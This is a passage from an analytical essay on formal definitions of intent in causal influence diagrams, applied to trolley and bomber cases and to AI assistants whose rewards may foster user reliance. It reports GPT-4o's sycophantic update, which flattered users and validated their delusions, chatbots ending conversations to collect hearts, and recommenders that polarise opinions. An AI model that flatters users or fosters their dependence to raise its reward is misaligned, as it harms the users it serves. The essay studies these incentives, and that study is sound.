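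An older definition, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues published in 2015, also doesn't count the deaths as intended. In Ashton's restatement, an agent intends an outcome if forbidding that outcome would change the agent's best policy. If the insurer could not pay, the owner would go shopping, so the owner intends the payment. If the passengers could not die, the owner would still plant the bomb. This definition is close to subtractive intent because both take an outcome away from the agent, although Carey presents subtractive intent as the answer to a question that nobody had studied.

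### A formula for oblique intention

Ashton adds oblique intention to these definitions as a separate concept. Suppose an agent takes action *a* and directly intends the outcome *O* = *o*. The analyst chooses a confidence level *C* between 0 and 1, such as 0.95. The agent obliquely intends a side effect *S* = *s* if, by the agent's own estimate, at least one of these conditions holds:

Pr<sub>*a*</sub>(*S* = *s*) > *C*

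Pr<sub>*a*</sub>(*S* = *s* | *O* = *o*) > *C*

The first condition covers side effects that are almost certain to follow from the action, and the second covers those that are almost certain if the agent gets what it wants. Without the second condition, a bomber could avoid oblique intention by using an unreliable bomb. Ashton shows this with a bomb that has only a 1.5 percent chance of exploding, so the probability that the passengers die is 0.015, far too low for the first condition. But if the owner gets the insurance money, the bomb must have exploded and the passengers must have died, so the probability in the second condition is 1.

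Neither condition mentions the agent's utility. By this definition, Bob obliquely intends to destroy Alice's car, and the agent that builds the factory obliquely intends the pollution. Now consider a recommender that earns 6 clicks from polarising posts and 5 from neutral ones, and gets no extra clicks when users' opinions harden. It has no ICI on opinions and does not directly intend to change them. But if it predicts that 99 percent of the users who see the polarising posts will harden their opinions, it obliquely intends that change.

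The formula probably counts too many outcomes as obliquely intended. If the airport closes every night at midnight, the probability that it closes on the night of the bombing is also above *C*, even though the bomb doesn't cause the closing. Ashton notices the milder oddity that the owner obliquely intends not to go shopping. Ashton's verbal definition in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* also requires the action to cause the side effect. Adding this requirement to the formula would exclude the airport's closing.

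That paper's definition of direct intention is too broad if taken literally. It says an agent directly intends a result if the agent could foresee causing it, was free to act otherwise, and either aimed at the result or had an alternative that was less likely to cause it. Ashton defends the clause about alternatives as a fair description of how courts infer people's aims from their actions. But that clause makes the passengers' deaths directly intended, since going shopping would have been less likely to kill them. Almost any foreseeable side effect would then count as directly intended, so the separate category of oblique intention would add little.

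Another difficulty is how to treat people who do harm to prevent something worse. Ashton discusses a father who throws his child out of a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the child would otherwise die. The legal scholar J. C. Smith proposed that nobody obliquely intends a result that they are acting to avoid. Ashton's formula is partly consistent with this proposal, because it does not allow the opposite of an intended outcome to count as a side effect. If the father intends the child to survive, he does not obliquely intend the child's death, however likely it is, but he does obliquely intend the injury. Ashton accepts that a theory of intention cannot settle every such case, and notes that the law has other ways to excuse people, such as the defence of necessity.

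Ashton expects algorithms to cause harm more often as a side effect than on purpose, which makes oblique intention the more useful concept for a court. It should also be easier to establish, since the court need not work out the algorithm's aim if the harm was almost certain to follow from the action. The court would still need to know what the algorithm predicted. Some learning systems, including many that have mastered games, choose actions by their estimated long-run reward and never explicitly predict what those actions will cause, so it is hard to say what such a system could have foreseen about the passengers.

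## An assistant its users come to rely on: four reward designs compared

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for help with a spreadsheet. The assistant can build the spreadsheet or teach the user how to build one. Users who receive finished spreadsheets come to rely on the assistant, while most of those who receive lessons don't. We can make this reliance irrelevant to the assistant's choice, essential to it, an added benefit, or a drawback by changing only the reward.

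### Doing the task or teaching it

The reward is a score for the quality of the help, plus or minus an amount if the user comes to rely on the assistant. Nothing in the example is random, and the assistant observes nothing before it decides.

| Design | Quality of doing the task | Quality of teaching | Reliance adds | Reward for doing | Reward for teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 8 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
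| Reliance needed | 6 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Welcome bonus | 8 | 7 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Unwelcome cost | 8 | 7 | −0.5 | 7.5 | 7 |

In all four designs, the optimal policy is to do the task, so an observer would see the same behaviour and the same rise in reliance. The formal tests depend on two situations that never occur. In one, the assistant does the task but reliance stays as low as if it had taught the user. In the other, it teaches the user but reliance rises as if it had done the task.

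| Design | Doing, with low reliance | Teaching, with high reliance | ICI on reliance? | Is reliance intended? | Impact incentive on reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 8 | 7 | No | No | Yes |
| Reliance needed | 6 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Welcome bonus | 8 | 10 | Yes | Depends on the diagram | Yes |
| Unwelcome cost | 8 | 6.5 | Yes | No | Yes |

The quality-only design is the only one in which doing the task with low reliance would earn the same reward as the agent actually gets for doing it. The other three designs therefore have an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on reliance. This includes the design that penalizes reliance, for the same reason as in the factory pollution example.

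To test whether the assistant intends reliance, we ask whether teaching would be at least as good as doing the task if teaching led to high reliance. In the reliance-needed design it would, since teaching would then score 10 and doing scores 9. In the quality-only and unwelcome-cost designs it would not. In those two designs, teaching would be as good as doing if its quality rose to 8, whatever happened to reliance, so the assistant intends the quality and not the reliance. The additive and subtractive kinds of intention agree in every design because the reward is a sum, so adding an effect to teaching raises teaching's reward by as much as removing that effect from doing lowers doing's reward.

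Suppose 60 in 100 users can no longer manage alone if the assistant does the task for them, compared with 10 in 100 if it teaches them. If the baseline is teaching and the threshold is 20 users in 100, all four designs have an impact incentive. If the baseline is an older assistant that also did the task, none of them has one. With either baseline, the impact incentive does not distinguish between the designs.

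### A bonus the assistant did not need

In the welcome-bonus design, the assistant would do the task even if nobody came to rely on it, because the task alone earns 8 points and the alternative earns 7. Reliance adds 3 points. The philosopher Frances Kamm has discussed this kind of bonus in human action. There is an ICI, but whether the assistant intends the reliance depends on how the analyst draws the diagram.

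The simplest diagram has a direct arrow from the decision to the reward, representing quality, and a second route through reliance. If the assistant taught and users came to rely on it anyway, the reward would be 10, which is less than 11, so fixing reliance alone is not enough. The definition by Ward and colleagues also allows fixing the reward itself, but fixing it at 11 would be enough without reliance, so a minimal set of fixed variables cannot contain both. On this diagram, the assistant does not intend the reliance.

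Now suppose the analyst gives quality its own node between the decision and the reward. The assistant and its rewards are unchanged, but the analyst has one more variable to hold fixed.

| Fixed at its value when the assistant does the task | Reward for teaching | At least 11? |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 8 | No |
| Reliance | 10 | No |
| Quality and reliance | 11 | Yes |

Quality and reliance together form a minimal set, so the assistant now intends both. The analyst could get the same result without a quality node by splitting the reward into two utility nodes, one for quality and one for reliance, whose sum the agent maximizes. It seems wrong for what an agent intends to depend on how the analyst writes down the reward.

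The two diagrams give different conditions for when the assistant intends the reliance, and each is a reasonable idea of sought influence. With a quality node, the assistant intends the reliance however small the bonus is. If reliance added only 0.01, doing the task would earn 8.01, and teaching would still need both the higher quality and the reliance to match it. Without a quality node, the assistant intends the reliance only if doing the task gives no higher quality than teaching, so that reliance decides the choice.

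A natural reply is that the more detailed diagram must be the correct one. However, further detail can reverse the result again. Suppose quality is the sum of two scores, one for accuracy and one for how much the user learns:

| | Accuracy | Learning | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Teaching | 3 | 4 | 7 |

If the assistant taught but the result were as accurate as its own work, it would earn 8 + 4 = 12 even with low reliance. That is more than 11, so accuracy alone is enough. Any set containing both accuracy and reliance is therefore larger than necessary, and reliance without accuracy is not enough, so the assistant no longer counts as intending the reliance. The answer has changed from no to yes and back to no, although the assistant's behaviour and reward have stayed the same.

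Ward and colleagues could answer that the diagram should represent the agent's own beliefs, so the right level of detail is whatever the agent uses. But a neural network may not represent quality at a single level of detail. Carey warns that the presence of an ICI can also be sensitive to modelling assumptions, but here it isn't sensitive to the level of detail, since comparing 8 with 11 gives the same result in all three diagrams.

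The difficulty doesn't come only from the drawing. Either of the assistant's reasons for doing the task would be enough by itself, whereas none of Alice's reasons for giving to charity was. Without the reliance, the assistant would still do the task for its quality, for a reward of 8 against 7 for teaching. If doing the task were no better than teaching in quality, the assistant would still do it for the reliance, for a reward of 10 against 7. The 2015 definition by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues considers what the agent would do if an outcome could not happen, so it implies that the assistant intends neither the reliance nor the better quality. That is hard to accept when these are the only two things that favour doing the task. Ordinary judgments about people don't help much. Someone who would visit a friend for the company alone, or for the dinner alone, may go for either reason or for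 both, and comparing outcomes would not tell us which.

For a developer, it may be more useful to ask what the assistant would do if circumstances changed. Suppose the developer improves the lessons. In the quality-only design, the assistant switches to teaching once a lesson scores more than 8, but in the welcome-bonus design the lesson has to score more than 11. If lessons score 9 or 10, teaching is the better help, but the assistant with the welcome bonus keeps doing the task for the sake of the reliance. The bonus was harmless at first, but it now decides what the assistant does, even though the developer hasn't changed how reliance is rewarded. The ICI was there from the start, so it would have served as a warning.

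With a path-specific objective, the assistant would teach in the reliance-needed design. In the welcome-bonus design, it would keep doing the task until a lesson scored more than 8, so the correction would make a difference only once the lessons improved.

### What developers reward

To decide which design a real assistant resembles, we need to know what its developer rewards. Meta has published two unusually detailed accounts of this. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot partly on "love" reactions, the heart emojis users can attach to replies. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they trained a separate model to predict a reply's chance of getting one. They added this prediction to rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts.

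In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent and the weight of 0.3 raised it by 28 percent. Among the ten most common uses, the gains were largest in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The measured helpfulness of the replies fell by 4 percent with the lower weight and 16 percent with the higher one.

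Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. When the share of replies with a heart on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. But the training did not give the chatbot an incentive to make people come back, because the reward for a reply depended only on the conversation so far and the reply itself. Whether the user returned or came to rely on the chatbot later could not change that reward. There is no directed path from later reliance to the reward, so the graphical criterion rules out an ICI on later reliance. The training therefore resembles the quality-only design, with warmth counted as a large part of quality.

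The side effects fit this reading. The version with the highest weight on hearts used the word "bye" in 2.8 percent of its replies, compared with 0.72 percent without the weight, and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart as they leave, so saying goodbye was an easy way to earn one. A reward for keeping people in the conversation would be unlikely to have taught this behavior. Han and colleagues suggest exploring retention and trust as signals in future, and a reward for retention would add the path that is missing here.

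Meta's second account, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger and are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Meta tested each update for seven days by giving some users the new model and others the existing one. It measured breadth, the average share of periods in which a user engaged at all, and depth, the average amount of engagement among those who did. Seven of the eight models deployed between July 2024 and April 2025 improved on the one before, by up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth.

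The word "directly" needs qualifying, because the training again scored one reply at a time. The main reward came from a model that predicted which replies trained annotators would find more engaging. Nie and colleagues also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs up, but ended up using these predictions only to select training examples. Replies can score higher on the reward model while users engage less. For one model, the reward model scored the new replies above the old ones 70.7 percent of the time on prompts from users, well above the usual range, yet engagement depth fell by 2.9 percent.

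While the model is learning, later reliance cannot affect the score of a reply. When Meta compares finished models over a week, reliance can affect the result if users who rely on a character return more often. A diagram of this comparison has a path from the choice of model through reliance to engagement, so it admits an ICI, although the published figures don't establish one. Reliance that takes longer than a week to develop would not affect the result.

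OpenAI's best-known case has a similar structure. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update with a small group of users and got good results on their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and their patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The company was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that research part of its pre-release checks. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

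Hill and Valentino-DeVries investigated the episode for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at OpenAI. The summary also says that one candidate for the update, known internally as HH, did best in tests because its users came back more often. If that is right, the selection favored candidates whose users returned more often, and reliance may have added to a candidate's score, as it does in the reliance-needed and welcome-bonus designs.

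To tell those two designs apart, we would have to know whether HH would have won without any reliance. Its users may have come back because they found its answers better, or because they were starting to depend on it. According to passages quoted online from the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, people involved in training GPT-4o said that early versions trained heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. This suggests that the model's popularity did not come from greater ability, but users may simply have liked its manner, which is also a kind of quality. Comparing return rates among more users would not settle the question, because return rates, like click counts, measure only the total effect of quality and reliance.

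Developers could also build something like the unwelcome cost on purpose. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods, whereas Han and colleagues predicted a single reaction. The developer can give each behaviour a positive or negative sign. A negative sign on some indicator of dependence would give the assistant a reason to avoid making users dependent, and the developer would want the resulting ICI.

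### How much users depend on chatbots

Most evidence about users comes from studies that did not vary the reward. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomized experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to use it in problematic ways, and they socialized less with other people.

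The experiment assigned the voice and the type of conversation at random, but not the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people dependent, or dependent people may have used the chatbot more. Both voices at first seemed to reduce dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially for the neutral voice. Participants rated their own emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, according to a companion paper by OpenAI and MIT, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

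There is some doubt about what such scales measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' accounts of their own behaviour did not match some current measures of AI dependence, particularly those based on time. The engagement figures that companies publish may therefore be a poor guide to dependence. Someone may use an assistant for hours at work and manage easily without it, while someone else depends on a short conversation every night.

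Studies of individual conversations come closer to showing how dependence develops. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a qualitative study of AI companions, emotional dependence appeared with relational harm 25 times, the third-highest count for any category. One companion told a user that "it hurts to see you remain stuck", which the study interprets as care that may reinforce reliance. But we can't tell from a transcript whether the model learned such lines because they bring users back, because annotators found them kind, or because they appear in fiction.

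Some people had become attached to GPT-4o by the time OpenAI retired it in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose the model every day, and that many protested against losing it.

None of these studies compares an assistant that does tasks with one that teaches, or two assistants that differ only in whether the reward includes returning users. A company could run the second comparison. If the assistant rewarded for returning users produced more reliance, this would show that the reward caused the increase, which no survey of users can do.

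An easier check may be to look separately at first-time users, who have had no chance to come to rely on the assistant. If they rate lessons more highly than finished work, but the version that does the work has higher return rates a month later, the company has some evidence that its choice depends on reliance. If finished work does better on both measures, reliance is at most an added benefit. The check is imperfect because newcomers may want different things from people who stay, and a good lesson may lead people to return less often because they no longer need help.

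## Two bombers: do the definitions match intending and foreseeing?

Two pilots each fly a raid that kills ten thousand civilians. The *terror bomber* kills them to break the enemy's morale. The *strategic bomber*, sometimes called the tactical bomber, destroys a munitions factory and foresees that the people living around it will die. Both raids help win a just war. According to The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Bratman popularized this pair of cases, building on earlier ones by the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett.

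Many people think that the terror bomber acts wrongly and that the strategic bomber may act permissibly, even if both are equally certain to kill the same number of people. The *doctrine of double effect* offers an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a version from 1949 by Joseph Mangan, which permits an action with a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

- The action itself is good, or at least indifferent.
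- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect does not produce the good one.
- There is a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect.

The terror bomber fails the second and third conditions, because the deaths are his means. Traditional Catholic versions forbid such means absolutely. Secular versions may require only that a harm used as a means have a stronger justification than the same harm as a side effect.

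### Where the deaths lead

As causal influence diagrams, the two raids look like this:

- Terror bomber: raid → civilian deaths → broken morale → end of the war
- Strategic bomber: raid → destroyed factory → end of the war, and raid → civilian deaths

Suppose each pilot gains 100 if the war ends and loses 10 by flying. Each gets 90 from the raid and 0 from staying at base. If the terror bomber flew but the civilians survived, morale would hold and he would get −10, so he has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the deaths. If he stayed at base and the civilians died anyway, he would get 100, which is more than 90, so he also intends the deaths. In the strategic bomber's diagram, no path runs from the deaths to the end of the war, so the graphical criterion rules out both the ICI and the intention. So far, the definitions match the usual verdict.

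In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett gives a similar test without diagrams. He asks each pilot whether he would have been less likely to fly if he had believed no civilians would die. The answer depends on what else the pilot has to imagine.

| What changes in the pilot's beliefs | Terror bomber | Strategic bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Only the deaths | Flies | Flies |
| The deaths and whatever they would cause | Cancels | Flies |
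| The deaths, whatever they would cause, and whatever would have caused them | Cancels | Cancels |

In the first row, the terror bomber still believes that morale will break, so he flies. In the last row, the strategic bomber reasons that if nobody dies, his bombs must have missed the factory. Only the middle row distinguishes the two pilots, and Bennett settles on it as the best account he can give of the difference.

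The middle row describes an intervention that forces the deaths to zero. This changes what follows from the deaths but does not affect the factory, whereas hearing that nobody died would be evidence about the factory. The formal definitions therefore provide a principled way to choose the reading that Bennett had to select himself. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, turns the same question into an experiment. To find out whether athletes train in order to win medals, a researcher could bar some of them from competitions and see whether they train less.

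### The pilot who regrets the deaths

The definitions stop matching the distinction between intending and foreseeing once the pilots care about the civilians. In this table, the deaths lower a regretful pilot's utility by 30 and don't change an indifferent pilot's.

| Pilot | Raid | Raid without the deaths | Staying at base, deaths happen anyway | ICI on deaths? | Intends deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
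| Terror, indifferent | 90 | −10 | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Terror, regretful | 60 | −10 | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| Strategic, indifferent | 90 | 90 | 0 | No | No |
| Strategic, regretful | 60 | 90 | −30 | Yes | No |

Both the additive and subtractive versions of formal intention give the usual verdict in every row, but the ICI does not. Everitt and colleagues write that ICIs ignore side effects, but their example is a variable with no path to utility, like the deaths in the case of the indifferent strategic bomber. The regretful bomber would do better if nobody died, so he has an ICI on the deaths for the same reason as the owner of the polluting factory.

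Treating an ICI as a sign of bad intent would therefore condemn the regretful strategic bomber, the better of the two. If both pilots could also choose a low approach that lowers their utility by 15 instead of 10 but kills a tenth as many people, the regretful pilot would take it, since 100 − 15 − 3 = 82 is more than 60. The indifferent pilot would keep to the old route, which gives 90 rather than 85. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any plausible version of double effect requires agents to try to minimize the harm they foresee, and Michael Walzer argues that they must accept extra risk to do so. An agent will accept a loss to reduce the deaths only if the deaths affect its utility, so a strategic bomber who meets this requirement will normally have an ICI on them.

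Bennett later went further, arguing in a passage quoted by E-International Relations that killing people as a side effect "is in a way worse than treating them as means", because they play no part in the killer's plan. This argument fits the regretful pilot much less well than the indifferent one, whose utility is the same however many people die.

### How dead do the civilians have to be?

Closeness also raises a difficulty for formal intention. The terror bomber needs the enemy to believe, until the war ends, that the civilians are dead. Bennett points out that their bodies need only be "inoperative" until then, so the plan would still work if they all stood up again afterward. By Bennett's own test, then, the terror bomber does not intend the civilians to die, although he knows that they will. Bennett considers this result absurd but can find no good way to avoid it.

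*Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes a similar case, in which someone's only defence against a lethal attacker is a flame-thrower at close range. Aquinas introduced double effect in a discussion of self-defence, and his followers can say that this person intends only to incapacitate the attacker.

In a causal influence diagram, the problem becomes a question of which nodes to draw. Replace the node for deaths with two nodes, one for the bodies being inoperative until peace comes and one for their being inoperative afterwards:

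- raid → inoperative until peace → broken morale → end of the war
- inoperative until peace → inoperative afterwards

No path runs from the second of these nodes to the end of the war, so an indifferent terror bomber has no ICI on the civilians staying dead and does not intend it. When the diagram had a single node for deaths, he had an ICI on that node and intended the deaths. Our redrawn diagram of the AI assistant kept the ICI on reliance because reliance was still a single node. Here we have split the harm into separate nodes, and the ICI on one of them disappears.

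Banning this way of dividing nodes would not work either. Bennett describes a politician who breaks up a trade union so that it cannot call a strike in December. The politician is sure that the union will never recover, but cares only about December. It seems right to say that he intends the union to be in disorder for that month and merely foresees that the disorder will last, but this relies on the same division that gives the absurd result for the bomber.

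The analyst might instead draw only the distinctions that the agent makes. Bennett considers a version of this idea, crediting it to Gilbert Harman. A pilot who thinks of death as a single thing would then intend all of it. But if he considers the distinction even once, perhaps because a philosopher has asked him the test question, he no longer intends the deaths from then on. This is a flaw in the definition, because merely considering a distinction should not be enough to improve the pilot's intentions.

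Warren Quinn replies by distinguishing *direct agency*, in which an agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further a purpose and this contributes to their harm, from *indirect agency*, in which this does not happen. Direct agency does not depend on whether the agent intends the harm itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, it "requires neither that harm itself be useful" nor that the useful thing have an especially close causal link to the harm. The terror bomber intends that the civilians' bodies lie still, which is enough for direct agency, whereas the strategic bomber intends nothing for them.

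We can apply this to diagrams by looking for a variable that describes the victims, that the agent intends to influence, and that contributes to their harm. The harm itself need not lie on a path to utility. This rule would catch a recommender that intends to make its users angry and hardens their opinions as a result, a case that checking for an ICI on opinions misses.

A drawback of the translation is that the analyst has to mark which variables describe people and which of those are harms, whereas the existing definitions treat all variables alike. Quinn's category of direct agency is also wide. It covers a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation, since the surgeon intends the operation for the patient, and much killing in self-defence. Quinn can accept this because he does not forbid direct agency and holds only that it needs a greater benefit to justify it.

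### Acting because of an effect without aiming at it

Frances Kamm thinks some effects are neither intended nor merely foreseen. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) discusses her example of a party whose hosts want to have fun. They foresee a big mess, and they would not hold the party if they had to clean it all up alone. They also foresee that their guests will feel indebted and help. Kamm says the hosts hold the party *because* the guests will feel indebted, but not *in order* to make them feel that way. She calls the principle based on this distinction the *doctrine of triple effect*. *Reducing Triple Effect to Double Effect* (Pruss, 2020) describes this further effect as a "defeater for the defeater", meaning that it removes an objection to the plan without being the plan's purpose.

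To apply the formal definitions to the party, we can assign utilities to its outcomes. The fun is worth 5, the mess is worth −8, and the guests' help is worth 7 if there is a mess to clear. The party has a total utility of 5 − 8 + 7 = 4, and a quiet evening has a utility of 0.

If the guests did not feel indebted, the party would be worth −3, so there is an ICI on their feeling indebted. Since −3 is worse than a quiet evening, the hosts also have subtractive intent. Additive intent gives Kamm's answer. If the hosts stayed in and their friends felt indebted anyway, there would be no mess to clear, so the evening would still be worth 0, which is less than 4.

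But additive intent agrees with Kamm only if a quiet evening is the sole alternative. The hosts could also hold the party and pretend that a cleaner is coming, so that nobody feels indebted. That party is worth −3, but it would be worth 4 if the guests felt indebted anyway. If the reference set includes this option, then under additive intent the hosts intend to make their guests feel indebted. As with the coffee robot's beans, the result depends on whether the reference set includes an alternative that leaves out only one step. The beans and the guests' sense of debt are alike in terms of utility, because the plans are not worth carrying out without them.

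There may be a difference in what the hosts would do next. If the guests seemed about to leave without helping, hosts who never aimed to make them feel indebted might let them go. An agent that maximizes total utility would drop a hint whenever hinting itself reduced utility by less than 7. It is hard to see how such an agent could act because of a useful effect without also acting in order to get it.

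Kamm uses triple effect to explain a puzzle by Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may turn it. In Thomson's *loop case*, the side track curves back towards the five, and they survive only because the trolley hits the one person and stops. Thomson thinks the bystander may turn the trolley here too, because an extra bit of track cannot make a major moral difference. Yet this seems to use the one person's death as a means of saving the five. On Kamm's account, the bystander turns the trolley because it will hit the one person, not in order to hit him.

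If the bystander's utility falls by 1 for each death, turning the trolley is worth −1 and leaving it is worth −5. Turning it without hitting the one person is also worth −5, because the trolley then loops back and kills the five. There is both an ICI on hitting him and subtractive intent to hit him. This result fits Liao's argument that Kamm's distinction does not seem to apply to the loop case even if it is sound. Liao also doubts that the distinction matters morally.

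McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, rejects Thomson's judgment about the loop. He supposes that, after turning the trolley, the bystander finds that she could free the person on the side track in time. If the side track is an ordinary one, she clearly must free him. In the loop, she has a reason to leave him there, because she needs his body to stop the trolley. McMahan thinks she must still free him, and that it is then hard to see how she could have been entitled to send the trolley towards him.

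### Plans and comparisons of utility

Bratman characterizes intention largely by what the agent would do next. An agent who intends an outcome has to work out how to bring it about, rules out plans that conflict with it, and guides their conduct toward it. The terror bomber has to work out how to kill civilians, rules out operations that would save them, and checks whether they have died. The strategic bomber is just as sure that they will die, but he does none of these things.

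Comparing utilities can reproduce the third mark if the model has a second decision. If the first raid leaves the civilians alive, the terror bomber gains by flying again, because another flight reduces utility by 10 and breaking morale adds 100. The strategic bomber stays at base because the factory is already destroyed. So the terror bomber has a response incentive on the deaths as well as an ICI, like the recommender that polarises users again if their opinions are still weak.

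The second mark is harder. Suppose the army could also move some troops, which would gain each pilot 20 but lead the enemy to evacuate the city.

| | Raid only | Troops only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terror bomber | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Strategic bomber | 90 | 20 | 110 |

The terror bomber leaves the troops where they are and the strategic bomber moves them, as Bratman would expect. But the terror bomber has not ruled out any options. If moving the troops gained 95, he would drop the raid for an improvement of 5. People with a settled plan normally don't reopen it for so little, and on Bratman's account this stability is part of what makes the plan an intention.

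The first mark has no counterpart in the definitions. A structural causal influence model lists every available decision, so an optimal agent has no means left to work out. Ward and colleagues say they want to capture the intention *with which* an agent acts, as distinct from intentions for the future. They do claim to capture commitment, arguing that an agent that chooses a policy has committed itself to its later decisions. But that commitment comes from how the model describes the choice, and nothing in the model makes the agent stick to it. Older computer models of belief, desire and intention give plans a larger role, but Ward and colleagues object that these models usually treat intention as a basic notion and do not combine easily with statistical learning.

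The definitions leave out plans, so they miss a distinction that one of McMahan's cases illustrates. A military facility stands next to a children's hospital, and one bomb will destroy both. McMahan thinks that a pilot can deliberate about the reasons for the raid and then decide whether to fly it as a tactical bomber or as a terror bomber. Two pilots could have the same values and beliefs, including the belief that either the loss of the facility or the terror caused by the children's deaths would be enough to end the war. Yet one could plan to win by destroying the facility and the other by killing the children.

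For both pilots, the raid is worth 90 with or without the children's deaths, so neither has an ICI on the deaths. For both, staying at base would be worth 100 if the children died anyway, so both have additive intent. Each definition gives the same answer for both pilots because their utilities are the same in every situation. Someone who thinks the pilots intend different things must hold that intention depends on more than beliefs and utilities.

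### Predicting what people say about trolleys

Even if the definitions miss part of what philosophers mean by intention, they may still describe how people judge it. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) tested this with influence diagrams. Its test for intention, as before, is whether removing a result would change the agent's best policy. The bystander would still turn the trolley if the man on the ordinary side track were not there, so she does not intend to hit him. She does intend to save the five people, because she would leave the switch alone if they were not there.

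In the loop, she intends the trolley to hit the man, but she does not intend to kill him, because a collision he survived would stop the trolley just as well. This is Bennett's problem again, and it arises here because the model's diagram has separate nodes for hitting the man and killing him. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues nevertheless treat the intended collision as an intention to harm. They suggest that this explains an earlier finding that people judge turning the trolley less permissible in the loop than on the ordinary side track.

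Their own experiment instead used the ordinary side track. They recruited 100 people online and showed them 11 versions of it, with one, two or five strangers, or the brother of Hank, the man at the switch, on either track. Hank turned the trolley in every version. Participants said whether this was permissible, whether he did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order to spare the others. They also used a slider to say whether Hank thought that all lives should count equally or that only loved ones mattered.

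The model assumes an observer who does not know Hank's values and infers them from his choice. If he sends the trolley from one stranger towards two, he is unlikely to value all strangers' lives equally, so the probability that he wanted someone dead goes up. If he does it to save his brother, there is a more innocent explanation. The model then predicts permissibility from a weighted average, with a weight of 0.8 on the probability that Hank intended harm and 0.2 on the number of lives saved or lost.

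Its predictions correlated at 0.97 with the participants' average answers. A version with three free parameters instead of five reached 0.95. People inferred an intention to kill most strongly when Hank saved no more lives than he took, or when he killed his brother.

This is a good fit, but it is not evidence that people separate means from side effects as the model does, because the deaths were a side effect of saving the others on all 11 tracks. The tracks differed in how much the choice revealed about Hank's wishes. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on the direction of earlier results for the contrast between the side track and the loop, which corresponds to the two bombers.

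People's judgments of intention may also depend on their moral views. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent who turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and towards a workman. If we say that this agent intended the death, but that someone who turned the trolley to save five people did not, the reason may be our disapproval, and double effect cannot then explain that disapproval. A more charitable explanation, based on the 2015 model, is that a terrible choice is evidence of terrible wishes. The participants answered both kinds of question about every case, so their answers don't show which judgment came first.

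### Does intention decide what is permissible?

Thomson and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon deny that the difference between the bombers could make one raid permissible and the other not. As McMahan reports, Thomson imagines a pilot who asks in advance whether he may bomb the facility beside the hospital. She writes that it would be a "queer performance" to answer that it depends on what he would be intending, as if he had to look inward to find out. On her view, the reasons for and against the raid are facts about the world and are the same for both pilots.

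McMahan replies that people rarely have a fixed intention before they have decided whether an act is permissible, so they would have no intention to examine. But if a pilot already plans to terrorize the enemy, we can tell him that he may not drop the bomb for that reason.

Scanlon objects that permissibility concerns options we can choose between, and we cannot choose what to see as a reason. McMahan answers with a man who could easily save a stranger but does not see the stranger's need as a reason to act, and has no other reason to help. If Scanlon were right, this man could not choose to help, and letting the stranger die would be permissible. McMahan says we condemn him anyway, because he could have thought harder about it.

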